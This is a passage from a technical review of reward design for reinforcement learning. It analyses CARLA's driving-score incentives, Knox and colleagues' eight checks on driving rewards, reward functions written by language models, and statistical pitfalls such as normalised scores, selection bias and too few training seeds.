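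Before March 2025, each infraction multiplied the score by a fixed factor. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets the factor at 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. CARLA changed the rule because participants had found they could score higher by ending a route early than by trying to finish it. Under the old rule, a car that hits four vehicles, evenly spaced along the route, scores 13.0 if it finishes but 18.0 if it stops halfway, after two collisions.

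*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) analysed this incentive before the change. If infractions occur at a steady rate and would reduce the score by a factor *q* over the whole route, the old score after a fraction *x* of it is about

$$100\,x\,q^{x},$$

which peaks before the end whenever *q* is below about 0.37. Agents of the time were often in that range. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) puts the highest score on Leaderboard 2.0 at 6.8 out of 100.

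Under the new rule, the car with four collisions scores 26.3 for finishing and 20.8 for stopping halfway. With a steady infraction rate, driving on always raises the score. But the incentive to stop remains when the danger is concentrated near the end. A car that has completed 90% of the route without an infraction has 90 points. If its chance of hitting a pedestrian in the last stretch is more than one in five, stopping gives it a higher expected score.

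A car that collides at a constant rate also scores lower on longer routes. With one vehicle collision per kilometre, a car that finishes scores 58.8 on a one-kilometre route and 12.5 on a ten-kilometre one. Under the old rule, the scores would be 60 and 0.6. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports a normalised score on long routes for this reason. It also reports the success rate on Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA scenarios, and notes that this measure ignores the severity of failures.

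### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the rewards in 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail and corresponded with most of their authors. They propose eight checks, none of which requires training a new policy.

| Check | What it looks for | Result for the driving papers |
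|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome, without a guarantee that this is harmless | Shaping in 13 of 19 papers, and arguably in 2 more |
| Order of preference | Two drives that people and the reward rank in opposite orders | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
| Tolerance of risk | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked have equal returns | All 9 accept more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
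| Loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained policies that the reward encourages | No catastrophic case, but one racing agent kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that people care about and the reward omits | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | No count; penalties for both collisions and repair costs are an example |
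| Trial-and-error design | Adjusting the reward until the agent learns well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward, discount, episode end or step length | 9 of 10 papers studied in detail |

Failing one of the first four checks shows a flaw in the reward. Failing one of the others is only a warning.

Shaping means adding rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving. The papers penalised lane changes, rewarded overtaking, or penalised any steering away from straight ahead. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail came with a separate statement of the true reward or a guarantee such as potential shaping provides. Only two of the eight papers acknowledged the shaping. One of them,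 by Jaritz and colleagues, reported that the shaping kept their racing car in the middle of the track and away from the best line. Classifying a reward as shaped involves judgement, as Knox and colleagues admit, because the papers did not state a true reward to compare it with.

### A crash compared with a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared an imaginary trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. They assumed anyone would choose the parked car over a certain crash. They could estimate the returns of both trips for nine of the ten rewards.

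The reward in the original CARLA paper (Dosovitskiy et al., 2017) gives one point per metre of progress. It subtracts up to 2 points for leaving the lane but only 0.00002 for complete collision damage, which a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress offsets. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that crashes partway scores 501, while a car that stays parked scores 0.

Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return, and these are exactly the seven that Knox and colleagues classify as shaped. This makes sense because a car collects credit for speed or distance until it crashes, and a modest penalty doesn't cancel that credit. Potential shaping would have avoided the problem. If the potential measures progress and drops to zero when the episode ends, a car that crashes loses all the credit it has collected.

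The third check asks how many successful trips the reward requires for each crash before driving is better than staying parked. The break-even number is

$$n = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}},$$

where *G* is the return of each trip. Isele and colleagues, in a 2018 paper on crossing intersections, charged 0.01 points per time step and 10 for a collision and gave 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues estimate returns of −1 for staying parked, −10.1 for a crash and 0.8 for a success. So *n* is 9.1 / 1.8, or about five successes per crash. The crossing is about 20 metres long, which makes the break-even rate one crash every 0.11 kilometres.

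The other reward that passed the second check comes from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, and breaks even at 1.02 kilometres per crash. (The appendix gives a crash return of −515.71, which omits the speed-dependent part of the penalty. Including it makes the return about −2,342, and the figure of 1.02 kilometres is then correct.) This was the most cautious of the nine rewards, but Knox and colleagues estimate that a car could still break even under it while crashing 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States.

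The comparison is rough, but no plausible correction would close a 2,000-fold gap. The human figures include only collisions reported to the police, while a simulator records every contact. The return for staying parked also often depends on a time limit that researchers chose for convenience. Isele and colleagues allowed 20 seconds in some scenarios and 60 in others. With the 60-second limit and otherwise the same assumptions, a parked car's return is −3 and the break-even distance falls from 110 metres to about 50.

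Researchers may keep the collision penalty low deliberately, because an unskilled agent can learn never to move if the penalty is too high. To break even at 2,000 kilometres per crash, Isele and colleagues would have had to raise their penalty from 10 to about 180,000. Knox and colleagues suggest that researchers can instead start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and increase it to its true value as the driving improves. They leave it to later work to show that agents can learn well from rewards that pass the checks.

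CARLA's driving score also fails the second check. A parked car scores 0, while a car that hits a pedestrian halfway along its route and stops there scores 25. This does little harm on a leaderboard, where every entrant has to drive. It would matter if someone used the score as the fitness function for a reward generator, because a policy could then score higher by driving when it should refuse.

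Knox and colleagues also describe two imaginary taxi services. One always drops its passengers off halfway, while the other completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second, but both get the same score on a measure based on the share of the route completed. Without infractions, both would average 50 on CARLA's leaderboard.

They list eight kinds of outcome that a driving reward might need to cover: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the outside world. CARLA's score covers progress, collisions and some traffic law, and accounts for time mainly by penalizing slow driving. It does not penalize a car for braking hard and late at every junction, as long as the car stops in time.

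A review of this kind can show what a reward formula favours, which is hard to learn from the behaviour of a policy that may have been trained badly, but not how much the formula, as opposed to the learning algorithm, contributed to a particular policy's crashes. Most of the papers that used shaped rewards reported other measures instead of the return, so readers could not separate the two causes. The 19 papers are also not a random sample. Knox and colleagues included all 13 that they found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues and chose the other six from respected driving venues. All 19 date from 2017 to 2020, so they provide no direct evidence about rewards written since.

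### Generated rewards in city traffic

In newer driving experiments, language models write the reward. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents OGR, a system built from several copies of GPT-4o, a model that handles both text and images. One copy sets the goal for each stage of training. Others write the reward code and choose the curriculum, the sequence of easier and harder traffic conditions in which the agent practises. OGR trains five policies in parallel, each with its own reward and curriculum. It then tests the policies, rates video clips of their driving, and carries the best policy, with its reward and curriculum, into the next stage.

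The policy picks one of five target points and one of five speeds, and decides whether to change lanes. A conventional controller turns these choices into steering and acceleration. CARLA's autopilot drives the other cars, each with a randomly chosen driving style. An episode is a success if the car reaches its destination in time without a collision.

Peng and colleagues tested each policy 100 times on a multi-lane overtaking task and reported success rates in dense traffic. All the policies were trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

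| Method | Who designed the reward | Who designed the curriculum | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Human expert | None | 62% |
| PPO with curriculum | Human expert | Human expert | 77% |
| AutoReward, first attempt | Language model | None | 48% |
| AutoReward, after five revisions | Language model | None | 70% |
| LearningFlow | Language model | Language model | 85% |
| OGR without the goal-setting copy | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 89% |
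| OGR | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 93% |

The AutoReward rows give the clearest evidence about rewards because they use no curriculum. The language model's first reward did much worse than the expert's, but after five rounds of revision it scored 8 points higher. Adding a curriculum to the expert's reward raised the score by 15 points, so OGR's lead over plain PPO doesn't measure the effect of its rewards alone. Peng and colleagues don't report a version that combines OGR's rewards with a fixed curriculum.

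Some of the gaps are also small for 100 trials. The standard error of the difference between 93% and 89% is about 4 points, as large as the difference. Repeated trials of one policy don't measure variation between training runs.

The policy that scored 93% was co-trained through five stages of changing rewards, so the result doesn't show whether the last reward could train a new policy from scratch.

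OGR also worked with other learning algorithms, raising the success rate in dense traffic from 59% to 86% with DQN and from 63% to 85% with SAC. With minor changes to the prompts, it reached 94% on merging and between 90% and 99% at intersections without traffic lights. Its best overtaking policy still crashed in 7 of 100 dense-traffic trials. A scrape and a fatal collision lower the success rate equally. Success rate was also the fitness function, so the search had access to the measure used in the final evaluation, as in *Eureka*.

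### Racing without a ground-truth reward

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses no fitness function. Gran Turismo 7 is a racing game with realistic physics. Sony had already trained a superhuman agent for it, GT Sophy, with a reward that experts refined over time. That reward gives credit for progress and for passing opponents. It penalises leaving the track, hitting walls or cars, and abrupt or frequent steering changes, with an extra penalty for at-fault collisions.

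Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the one-sentence goal of winning races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, and a filter kept five of them for training. The filter used the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures agreement with earlier preferences, but Ma and colleagues concede that the filter probably helped little because it had too few preferences to work with. GPT-4.1 then compared the five trained agents in pairs, using video and recorded driving data, and one of the researchers wrote comments on the winner for the next round.

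After the last round, Ma and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the winning reward, for five times as long as in the search. Each new policy started last in a four-lap race against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. Its score was its finishing position, but it was ranked last if it spent too long off the track or touching other cars. They set each limit at the worst value among five GT Sophy agents.

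They repeated the whole search ten times. All ten final rewards produced agents within the limits, and three of these agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When GPT-4o wrote only one reward per round, eight searches produced agents within the limits and one beat GT Sophy. When a language model replaced the researcher's comments, only three searches produced agents within the limits, and one beat GT Sophy. The human comments seem to have mattered mostly for clean driving, which is the hardest part of the goal to write as a formula.

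The comparison between five rewards per round and one is partly a comparison of machine time. Training a production version of GT Sophy takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations. At that rate, the 20 shorter training runs in a search with five rewards per round take about 40 days of machine time, while a search with one reward per round takes about 8.

Ma and colleagues ran 100 races per evaluation and kept only the middle half by performance. This reduces the noise from unpredictable opponents, but it can discard the rare races with a bad collision. They used a single car and track, and the limits guaranteed that GT Sophy would pass.

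Ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents to check GPT-4.1's choices. The model agreed with them 74% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another (79%). When it had only video, without the recorded driving data, its agreement fell to 63%, so it relied heavily on that data.

A generated reward didn't have to resemble GT Sophy's to work well. Across the rewards in the search, similarity to GT Sophy's reward had a correlation of only −0.18 with finishing position, although these agents had not finished training. Ma and colleagues also adjusted the weights of two of the weaker final rewards until they correlated almost perfectly with the best one. Retraining on the first improved its results, while retraining on the second improved its finishing position but led to more collisions. Even a tiny remaining difference between two rewards can evidently affect how a policy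 drives.

### Old flaws in generated rewards

The newer rewards share some features that Knox and colleagues criticised. Of the 200 reward functions that GPT-4o wrote for Gran Turismo, 91% penalised jerky driving and 55% rewarded staying near the centreline, the same term that had kept Jaritz and colleagues' car off the best line. Peng and colleagues' sample plan for OGR's first stage lists lane-keeping and smooth control alongside reaching the destination. The training data of language models presumably includes many hand-written rewards of this kind.

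The OGR plan improves on most of the older rewards in that even a small collision penalty ranks a crash below staying parked. It suggests 80 to 100 points for arriving and at most 0.05 per step for progress. If a full trip takes 200 steps, a car that crashes halfway has collected at most 5 points, so any collision penalty above 5 would leave it with less than the zero a parked car gets. The reward's tolerance of risk is much harder to fix, because requiring 1,000 successful trips for each crash would take a collision penalty of about 110,000.

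Reward design by trial and error has also continued, with a language model making the adjustments. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned on short training runs may fail when a policy trains for longer, and that it favours the algorithm it was tuned with. Ma and colleagues reduced the first risk by retraining for five times as long, but they used the same algorithm. Peng and colleagues tried three algorithms, but OGR wrote new rewards during each one's training, so no algorithm learned from a reward tuned for another.

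Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to fully evaluate a learned driving reward without already knowing the true one. Their checks can still catch some errors. The crash test needs only the returns of two imagined trips, so a researcher could run it on every generated reward before any training.

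## Experiments that rank reward generators by task return

Ranking reward generators by task return makes sense because it tests reward functions on what they are for, which is training policies. Training may also expose flaws in the reward that nobody thought to check for. The test works for any kind of reward function, since the learning algorithm only needs a number at each step. A neural network, a page of Python and a vision model that grades camera images can all provide one.

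### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a reward network and a policy side by side, which set the pattern for preference learning. In tests, they and their successors used a simulated teacher that always prefers the clip with more ground-truth reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) object in *B-Pref* that people are less reliable than this, and they built a benchmark with six simulated teachers, five of which each depart from the perfect teacher in one way. A 2024 review, *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, calls it the first benchmark to compare preference methods consistently without expensive human feedback.

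| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with more ground-truth reward |
| Stoc | Chooses at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both clips have little reward |
| Equal | Calls two clips equal if their rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives the end of a clip more weight than the beginning |

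The Myopic teacher multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the clip, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight.

The reliability of the Stoc teacher depends on the scale of the reward. If two clips differ by 1 point, the teacher picks the worse one 27% of the time. Multiplying the reward by 10 reduces this to about once in 22,000 queries. With the same setting, the teacher can therefore make many errors on one task and almost none on another.

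Lee and colleagues score each method by its normalised return:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return with the learned reward}}{\text{average return with the ground-truth reward}}.$$

This score divides a method's return by that of a control run on the ground-truth reward, which only makes sense when returns are positive. On a task like Reacher, where every return is negative, a method with a return of −5 would score 1.25 against a control run with a return of −4, although it did worse. *B-Pref* avoids this problem because its two walking tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where rewards are never negative, and it uses the success rate on its two Meta-World tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole.

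The benchmark's first test compared PrefPPO, an updated version of the 2017 method, with PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm that uses SAC to learn from stored experience and recalculates the stored rewards whenever the reward network changes. PEBBLE did better in most settings, and by a wide margin on the robot-arm tasks. Lee and colleagues gave both methods the same pre-training and the same rule for choosing queries, so the main remaining difference was the reinforcement learning algorithm. The result is therefore good evidence that PEBBLE trains better policies, but it only weakly supports the claim that PEBBLE's learned rewards are better.

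Both methods often did badly with the Stoc and Mistake teachers, so results with a perfect teacher probably overstate how well a method will work with human teachers. On the four-legged walking task, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle, probably because the Oracle has to choose a winner even when two clips are practically the same, and the reward network then learns from a difference that hardly matters.

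### *Eureka* and the human-normalised score

*Eureka*, the 2023 system in which a language model writes reward code, usually runs five rounds of 16 candidate programs, so a full search trains 80 policies. Sampling in batches guards against programs that don't run. If each candidate had an independent 50% chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 in a round crashed would be 1 in 65,536. After each round, the language model receives a record of how every term of the best reward changed during training, along with the task score and episode length. A reward from a later round replaces the best so far only if it scores higher.

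*Eureka* tested reward functions written by GPT-4 on 29 tasks from Isaac Gym and Bi-DexHands, a set of tasks for two robot hands. It reported that they beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The best-known demonstration was a simulated hand that spins a pen. These results established generated reward code as a research topic, and later systems use *Eureka* as a baseline.

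Its scores on Isaac Gym tasks are human-normalised. The formula, in the form that later work uses, is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Method} - \text{Sparse}}{\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}}.$$

"Human" is the performance of a policy trained on the benchmark's expert-written dense reward, and "Sparse" is the performance of one trained directly on the evaluation measure. A method scores 1 if it matches Human and 0 if it matches Sparse.

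Suppose a method reaches 12 on some task and the human reward reaches 10. The score is (12 − 9)/(10 − 9) = 3.0 if the sparse baseline reaches 9, but (12 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 1.25 if it reaches 2, even though the method beats the human reward by 2 points in both cases. The closer the human reward is to the sparse baseline, the more the formula magnifies any difference between methods.

### Results since 2025

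Two newer systems keep *Eureka*'s basic loop but change how it searches for rewards. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the candidate rewards in a tree. The language model can revise a reward, combine it with high-scoring others in the tree, or try something deliberately different, and a search rule balances promising branches against neglected ones. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the language model write separate modules that each score one aspect of the task, and each reward is a weighted sum of these modules. Good modules stay in a pool for later rounds, and the system returns to the previous pool if a round goes badly.

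*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2025) replaces the hand-written reward with tests of a whole trajectory. For a running robot, the pass-fail tests might require a minimum height and speed, while other measures record how close the robot came to meeting those requirements. A fixed rule ranks pairs of trajectories by these results, and a network learns a reward from the comparisons, much as in preference learning.

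*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao et al., 2026) uses GPT-4o to split a task into stages and write a function that measures progress through them. The reward uses this function as the potential in potential-based shaping and adds a bonus for success. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan et al., 2026) fine-tunes a vision-language model to judge progress from camera images and uses its scores to improve a robot policy already trained on demonstrations.

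| Work | Tasks | Runs behind each figure | Baselines | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 7 from Isaac Gym, 10 from Bi-DexHands | 5 training seeds | Human reward, sparse reward, *Eureka*, Revolve (an evolutionary search) | Isaac Gym with GPT-4o: human-normalised score of 2.68, against 2.00 for *Eureka* and 2.03 for Revolve |
| Liu and colleagues | The same 17 | 5 training seeds, on the best reward from 3 searches | *Eureka* and RF-Agent, both rerun | Isaac Gym: 3.29, against 2.62 for RF-Agent and 2.14 for *Eureka*. Bi-DexHands: 71% success, against 65% and 66% |
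| Yu, Wu and Ke | DeepMind Control Suite | 10 training seeds | Ground-truth reward | With SAC, as good as the ground-truth reward or better. With PPO, similar on some tasks and far behind on others |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 from Meta-World, 5 from ManiSkill | 5 training seeds | Expert dense reward, a language-model planner, Text2Reward (reward code) | Nearly 100% success on two hard tasks where the comparison methods stay below 15% |
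| Wu and colleagues | ManiSkill | 1 trained policy, 5 evaluation seeds | Starting policy, simulator's reward, other vision-based rewards | 58.9% success, against 55.6% for the starting policy and 60.7% with the simulator's reward |

Most of these figures cannot be compared across rows. A human-normalised score of 1 means matching the performance of an expert's reward, while a normalised return of 1 means matching that of the ground-truth reward. Success rates depend on the tasks and the starting policy. Wu and colleagues start with a policy that already succeeds more than half the time, whereas the others train from scratch.

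Scores in the first two rows aren't directly comparable, even though the tasks and formula are the same. Liu and colleagues reran the competing methods but took the human and sparse scores from *RF-Agent*. On the Ant task, *Eureka* scored 5.77 when Gao and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and 12.35 when Liu and colleagues ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The newer language model may explain some of the rise, but MLREF reached 10.77 with GPT-4o. Something else in the set-up, perhaps the 20,000 rounds of final training, probably raised every score. If Liu and colleagues had trained a policy on the human reward under their own conditions, the human reward might have scored higher than the 6.75 they took from *RF-Agent*.

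Wu and colleagues also tested physical robots, where there is no ground-truth reward and researchers can only count successes. They used the progress scores to decide which recorded attempts a robot should imitate. Success rose on all four tasks, for instance from 28 to 37 out of 60 at opening a drawer. Scores from the same vision-language model without fine-tuning had inconsistent effects across tasks, raising success at pulling a tissue from its box from 5 to 57 out of 60 but lowering it on the drawer from 28 to 11.

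### One cabinet door

The average in the *MLREF* comparison depends heavily on a single task, Franka Cabinet, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet door. The human reward opens it 11% of the time and the sparse reward 4%, so the formula divides by 0.07. MLREF's success rate of 99.7% becomes a normalised score of 13.7, which is more than its scores on the other six tasks put together. Leaving the cabinet out reverses the order of *Eureka* and MLREF:

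| Method | Average over 7 Isaac Gym tasks | Average without Franka Cabinet | Tasks won, out of all 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 | 6 |
| RF-Agent | 2.62 | 1.49 | 3 |
| *Eureka* | 2.14 | 1.64 | 8 |

MLREF does succeed with the cabinet, where *Eureka* managed only 40%. But opening this door counts for more than running, hovering and turning objects combined because the human reward scores only 7 percentage points above the sparse reward, not because anyone chose that weight. Even this difference is uncertain. Across five seeds, the human score has a standard deviation of 7 points and the sparse score one of 8, so the difference has a standard error of nearly 5.

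The same task inflates the scores in *RF-Agent*. Without it, RF-Agent's average with GPT-4o falls from 2.68 to 1.34. RF-Agent still leads, but *Eureka* moves ahead of Revolve. Researchers could limit this effect by reporting the median score across tasks or by leaving success rates unnormalised, since they already have a natural zero and maximum.

On the ten Bi-DexHands tasks, where Liu and colleagues average plain success rates, MLREF leads *Eureka* by 4.4 percentage points. A rough calculation from the reported spreads gives a standard error of about 4 points for that difference. *Eureka* has the highest success rate on five of the tasks, RF-Agent on three and MLREF on two.

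The earlier ranking on these tasks also did not hold when the set-up changed. With GPT-4o-mini and 512 candidates per search, Gao and colleagues found that *Eureka* failed to reach half of the human reward's performance on tasks such as grasping an object and placing it in a bucket, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded the human reward. In Liu and colleagues' rerun, with a different language model and 80 candidates, *Eureka* succeeded at that task 71% of the time and RF-Agent 18%. Neither experiment is necessarily wrong, since the ranking seems to depend on the combination of search method, language model and budget. It is therefore weaker evidence about the search method alone than either paper's headline suggests.

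### The perfect reward that scores zero

On Isaac Gym, a generator that returned the evaluation measure itself would by definition get a human-normalised score of 0, because that measure is the sparse baseline. The name "sparse" is misleading for the Ant task, where the measure is the distance gained in each step and so gives feedback at every step. Yet the policy that Gao and colleagues trained on it reached only 0.14, while a policy trained on RF-Agent's reward reached 7.10 by the same measure.

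The evaluation measure is accurate by definition, and it ranks the second policy far above the first. A learner that maximised it would therefore not have stopped at 0.14, so the learner failed to optimise it within the allotted training. Gleave and colleagues warned of this false negative, and it occurs throughout the benchmark. In all seven tasks, training on the human reward produced a better policy, as judged by the evaluation measure, than training on the measure itself.

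The way episodes end may be part of the cause. On two tasks, a walking robot that must match a target velocity and a hovering drone, the measure is a negated error, so an episode that fails early can score higher, as can happen with a negative reward for the hopper. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

No learned reward can be more faithful to the ground truth than the ground truth itself, so one that scores above the ground-truth control run must be easier to optimise, or the result must be luck. Yu, Wu and Ke's learned rewards match or beat the Control Suite's own rewards, and any advantage must have one of these explanations. Ease of optimisation is useful if the aim is a trained robot, but it is different from accuracy, and either can raise the task return.

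Their Walker-Run experiment also shows what the ground-truth reward was willing to trade away. The suite's reward for this task is

$$r = \frac{3\,\text{stand} + \text{upright}}{4} \times \frac{5\,\text{move} + 1}{6},$$

where each term lies between 0 and 1. If the robot crouches so that *stand* drops to 0.8 but runs at full speed, it gets 0.85 per step. If it stands at full height and *move* drops to 0.8, it gets 0.83. The policy trained on this reward did in fact keep its torso upright and run fast without reaching the required height. The test-driven policy matched its speed and met the height requirement too, although it was less steady. Anyone who cares about all three requirements would learn more from the separate measurements than from the return.

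A low score can result from a poor reward or from a learner that fails to optimize it, and training curves can help distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues gave the agent its progress value directly as a reward at every step instead of using it as a potential. The learned reward kept rising during training while the success rate first rose and then fell, so the learner was optimizing the reward, but doing so eventually made it worse at the task.

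An example of generated code in the paper's appendix contains a mistake that would have this effect. The task is to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. The progress value rises towards 3 as the object approaches the goal, then drops to 1 on completion. An agent that receives this value as its reward at each step does best by holding the object just short of the goal. Using the same function as a potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The paper doesn't report whether this function caused the decline, but the example shows why potential shaping is useful when a language model writes the code.

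If the learned reward had stayed flat instead, the more likely explanation would have been a failure to optimise. A researcher who has a good policy from another source can check this by computing its return under the learned reward. If that return is higher than the trained policy's, training failed to maximise the learned reward.

### Rewards fitted to one learner

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth and colleagues (2023) studied the trial-and-error design that Knox and colleagues had criticised in the driving papers. Their computational experiments confirmed that designers can overfit a reward to a learning algorithm and its settings, so that the best reward for one learner is not the best for another. They then observed experts designing rewards and also found signs of overfitting. The experts tended to judge how good each state and action was on its own, although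 a learning algorithm maximises the sum of rewards.

The corridor robot from the first section shows that changing only the discount factor can change which behavior a reward favors. With an extra 0.5 for every step to the right and a discount factor of 0.9, the robot did best by never docking. With a discount factor of 0.5, walking straight to the dock returns 1.125 and shuttling between the first two cells forever returns 0.67, so the robot docks. A designer who tested only the lower discount factor would have approved a reward that fails with the higher one. Discount factors also differ in practice. Zhang and colleagues list 0.99 for SAC and 0.8 for PPO.

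Yu, Wu and Ke tested this directly by keeping their reward-learning method and replacing SAC with PPO. On several tasks, their method did worse with PPO than with SAC, relative to the ground-truth reward under the same learner. The PPO results alone would have made the method look much weaker. However, the reward was learned again alongside each policy, so the experiment compares whole methods and doesn't show how one finished reward performs with two learners.

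Tuning can also bias a comparison. Lee and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately for each environment, whereas Gao and colleagues used the benchmark's default PPO settings for all rewards. The benchmark's developers presumably chose those settings while training on their own dense reward. If so, the human reward had a small advantage, and the sparse baseline, which needs more exploration, may have had a large disadvantage.

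With a vision-based reward, the timing of calls to the reward model also affects task success. A query to the progress model of Wu and colleagues takes about a third of a second, so they query it every 10 steps and reuse the score in between. Another of their models compares the current image with an earlier one. When they increased the interval for that model from 5 steps to 16, without changing the model itself, success fell from 57.1% to 52.6%, below the starting policy's rate.

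### Choosing candidates by the test score

Searches in the style of *Eureka* choose among candidate rewards using the same measure that later ranks the methods, so luck biases the winning score upward. If 80 candidates were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would still be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average. Gao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both address this by training new policies on the winning reward before they report a result.

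The second consequence, which retraining doesn't remove, is that the search has fitted the reward to this particular measure, simulator and learner. The human reward in these tables is a single program, and how many versions its designers tried is unknown. "Better than human" therefore means that the search beat one published reward after 80 or more attempts, with access to the measure used for the comparison.

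Liu and colleagues found some evidence of such fitting. They searched with training runs of 3,000 rounds and tested with runs of 20,000. With the full system, the reward with the best search score also did best in the final test on all three tasks they examined. When they removed parts of the system, the search often chose rewards that scored well but did worse than expected in the final test, which they interpreted as overfitting. This supports their design, but it also means that search scores are a poor guide to final scores unless someone has checked that the two agree.

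Gao and colleagues add a further selection step by recording each run's highest checkpoint score, so a policy that peaks and then collapses is scored at its peak. This rule would greatly overstate the performance of the direct progress reward above, whose success rate rose and then fell. Reporting the last checkpoint would avoid the problem, as would choosing the checkpoint on one set of episodes and scoring it on another.

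The prompt can also include the success condition used in the evaluation. Zhang and colleagues give GPT-4o the distance at which the simulator counts an object as delivered, and their reward adds a bonus when the success condition holds. This is a legitimate way to build a controller for a task whose goal is known, but the language model supplies guidance towards a goal that someone else has defined, which is easier than working out the goal from a description or from people's choices.

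GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Flash may also have had less visible help from their training data. Isaac Gym dates from 2021 and Bi-DexHands from 2022, and the expert rewards for both are in public code that they may well have learned from. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report checking for this. Gao and colleagues come closest, since they modified two control tasks to test generalisation, but remembering the original task could still help a model with the modified one. Memory alone can't explain rewards that outperform the published ones, but it could provide a good first draft that the search then improves. Researchers could compare the generated code with the public code, or use tasks written after the model's training data ends.

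### What a few seeds can show

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can end with very different policies, and most of these papers use five seeds. With five, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 1.24 standard deviations to either side, if the results are roughly normal. On the Humanoid task, RF-Agent with GPT-4o averages 6.37 (95% interval 5.97 to 6.77) and the human reward averages 5.89 (4.88 to 6.90). The first interval lies inside the second, so five seeds are too few to establish that RF-Agent is better here, though it may be.

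The spreads that Gao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report come from training several policies with different seeds on a finished reward. They show how reliably that reward trains a policy, but not how much the reward would change if the language model repeated the search. Liu and colleagues ran three searches per task and kept the best. This is a fair comparison on budget, because the three searches together used about as many training runs as one *Eureka* search, but a user who runs only one of them should expect a worse result. To rank generators rather than individual rewards, researchers need to repeat the search and report every result, as Ma and colleagues did for Gran Turismo.

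The seeds in *Large Reward Models* cover even less of the experiment, because Wu and colleagues trained only one policy for each reward and evaluated it five times. The policy trained with their progress reward scored 3.3 points higher than the starting policy, and the one trained with the simulator's own reward scored 5.1 points higher. Evaluation noise alone gives the first gain a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the noise from training is unknown. The gain from the simulator's reward was also so small that the experiment had little room to separate rewards that fell between it and no further training.

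Lee and colleagues and Yu, Wu and Ke report the interquartile mean with 95% confidence intervals, over ten runs each. Agarwal and colleagues recommended this practice in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the runs, which makes it less sensitive to outliers than the mean while using more of the data than the median.

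The interquartile mean can also hide failures. If eight of ten runs reach 900 and two reach 0, the mean is 720 and the interquartile mean is 900. The higher figure may be the fairer summary for a learning algorithm that someone can simply restart, but a user of a reward generator needs to know that it has a one-in-five chance of producing a useless policy. The plain mean can hide failures too. On the Shadow Hand task, where a robot hand turns an object, MLREF averages 11.75 with a standard deviation of 9.69. Two runs near 0 and three near 20 would produce almost exactly those numbers, with no run close to the average. A paper with only five or ten runs has room to report the result of each one.

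## Experiments that retrain a policy on a frozen reward

Gleave and colleagues call the first section's example of states A, B and C a false positive. The learned reward swaps B and C but still gets a perfect score because the agent goes to A either way.

Training a new policy on the frozen reward can expose some hidden errors even in the same environment, because early in training the new policy visits states that the co-trained policy had stopped visiting. It can't expose the swap of B and C, since the new policy also finds A and stays there. To expose that error, the researcher has to change the environment, for instance by blocking the path to A.

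The corridor robot shows how retraining can fail even in the same environment. Suppose the co-trained robot walks straight to the dock, so nearly all its clips show steps to the right. The network then has little data on the reward for bumping into the wall in cell 0 and may give it a value of 0.2 by accident. The co-trained robot still docks because it no longer tries the wall. A new robot moves at random at first and soon bumps into the wall. With a discount factor of 0.9, bumping forever returns 2 and docking returns 0.81, so the new robot learns to stay at the wall. Any accidental value above 0.081 would have this effect.

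### A maze with a moved wall

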